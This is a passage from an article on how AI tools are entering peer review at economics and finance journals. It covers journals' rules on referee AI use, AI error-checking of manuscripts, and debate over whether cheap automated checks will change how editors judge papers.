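| *Journal of Finance* | Draft or edit the report and look up references, after checking the output |
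| *Journal of Financial Economics* | Improve the report's language and search the literature, but upload no part of the manuscript |
| *The Accounting Review* | Improve the report's language, but not have AI read the manuscript |
| *Contemporary Accounting Research* | Nothing |

Bans on referees using AI models are hard to enforce. In a randomised comparison at the AI conference ICML in 2026, 22.5% of the referees who were not allowed to use a model reported using one anyway. Toda thinks that bans on uploading manuscripts to a model are out of date. He argues that if journals required authors to post their papers publicly before submission, there would be no confidentiality to protect. That would work for most economics papers, which already circulate as working papers, but it would end anonymous review where journals still use it.

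*Econometrica* itself runs every conditionally accepted paper through an AI tool that looks for technical errors and unclear passages, and leaves referees to judge the paper's contribution. Because the referees have already finished their work by then, the tool can't cause the rejection of an unusual paper that no human has read, but it also doesn't save them any time.

### Could cheap checking restore the balance?

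Some researchers expect AI to repair part of the damage it does. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest "reviewer agents" that would flag inconsistent methods and verify claims, and the best models can now find nearly all known errors in test papers. Human referees do not always check papers carefully. Toda says that the *American Economic Review* rejected a correct comment he had coauthored, and that none of the referees seemed to have read the proofs. He is a party to the dispute, but his point is plausible because few referees have time to go through forty pages of algebra, which a language model can do quickly.

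An AI verifier found severe errors in most of the papers from Project APE. If papers like these reach journals in large numbers, an inexpensive technical check would remove many of them before a person has to read them. The usual objection is that errors are not what editors care about most. The 2017 guide given to GPT-4o tells referees that most submissions are correct and that decisions often depend on importance, but it may no longer be true that most submissions are correct.

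The check may not remain a useful signal of quality, though, because authors can run it themselves before they submit, and no journal forbids this. Once most do, nearly every submission will be free of detectable errors, and correctness will be no better than good prose is now at separating good papers from weak ones. Research would still improve because papers would have fewer errors. But editors would have to choose among correct, readable papers by their importance, and human referees often disagree about that.

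Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace that AI makes articles sound better when "the underlying argument isn't quite there" (*Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions*, 2026). The article presents this as a threat to the credibility of research. An error checker would not help much with such papers, since a weak argument may contain no mistakes.

Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, fears that reviews written with AI will favour safe papers. He also finds it unacceptable that authors wait half a year for reports that their own AI could have produced in seconds. Journals could test both points by having a model review old submissions and comparing its reports with the referees' reports and with what later became of the papers. Outsiders can't do this, because economics and finance journals keep their referee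 reports confidential.
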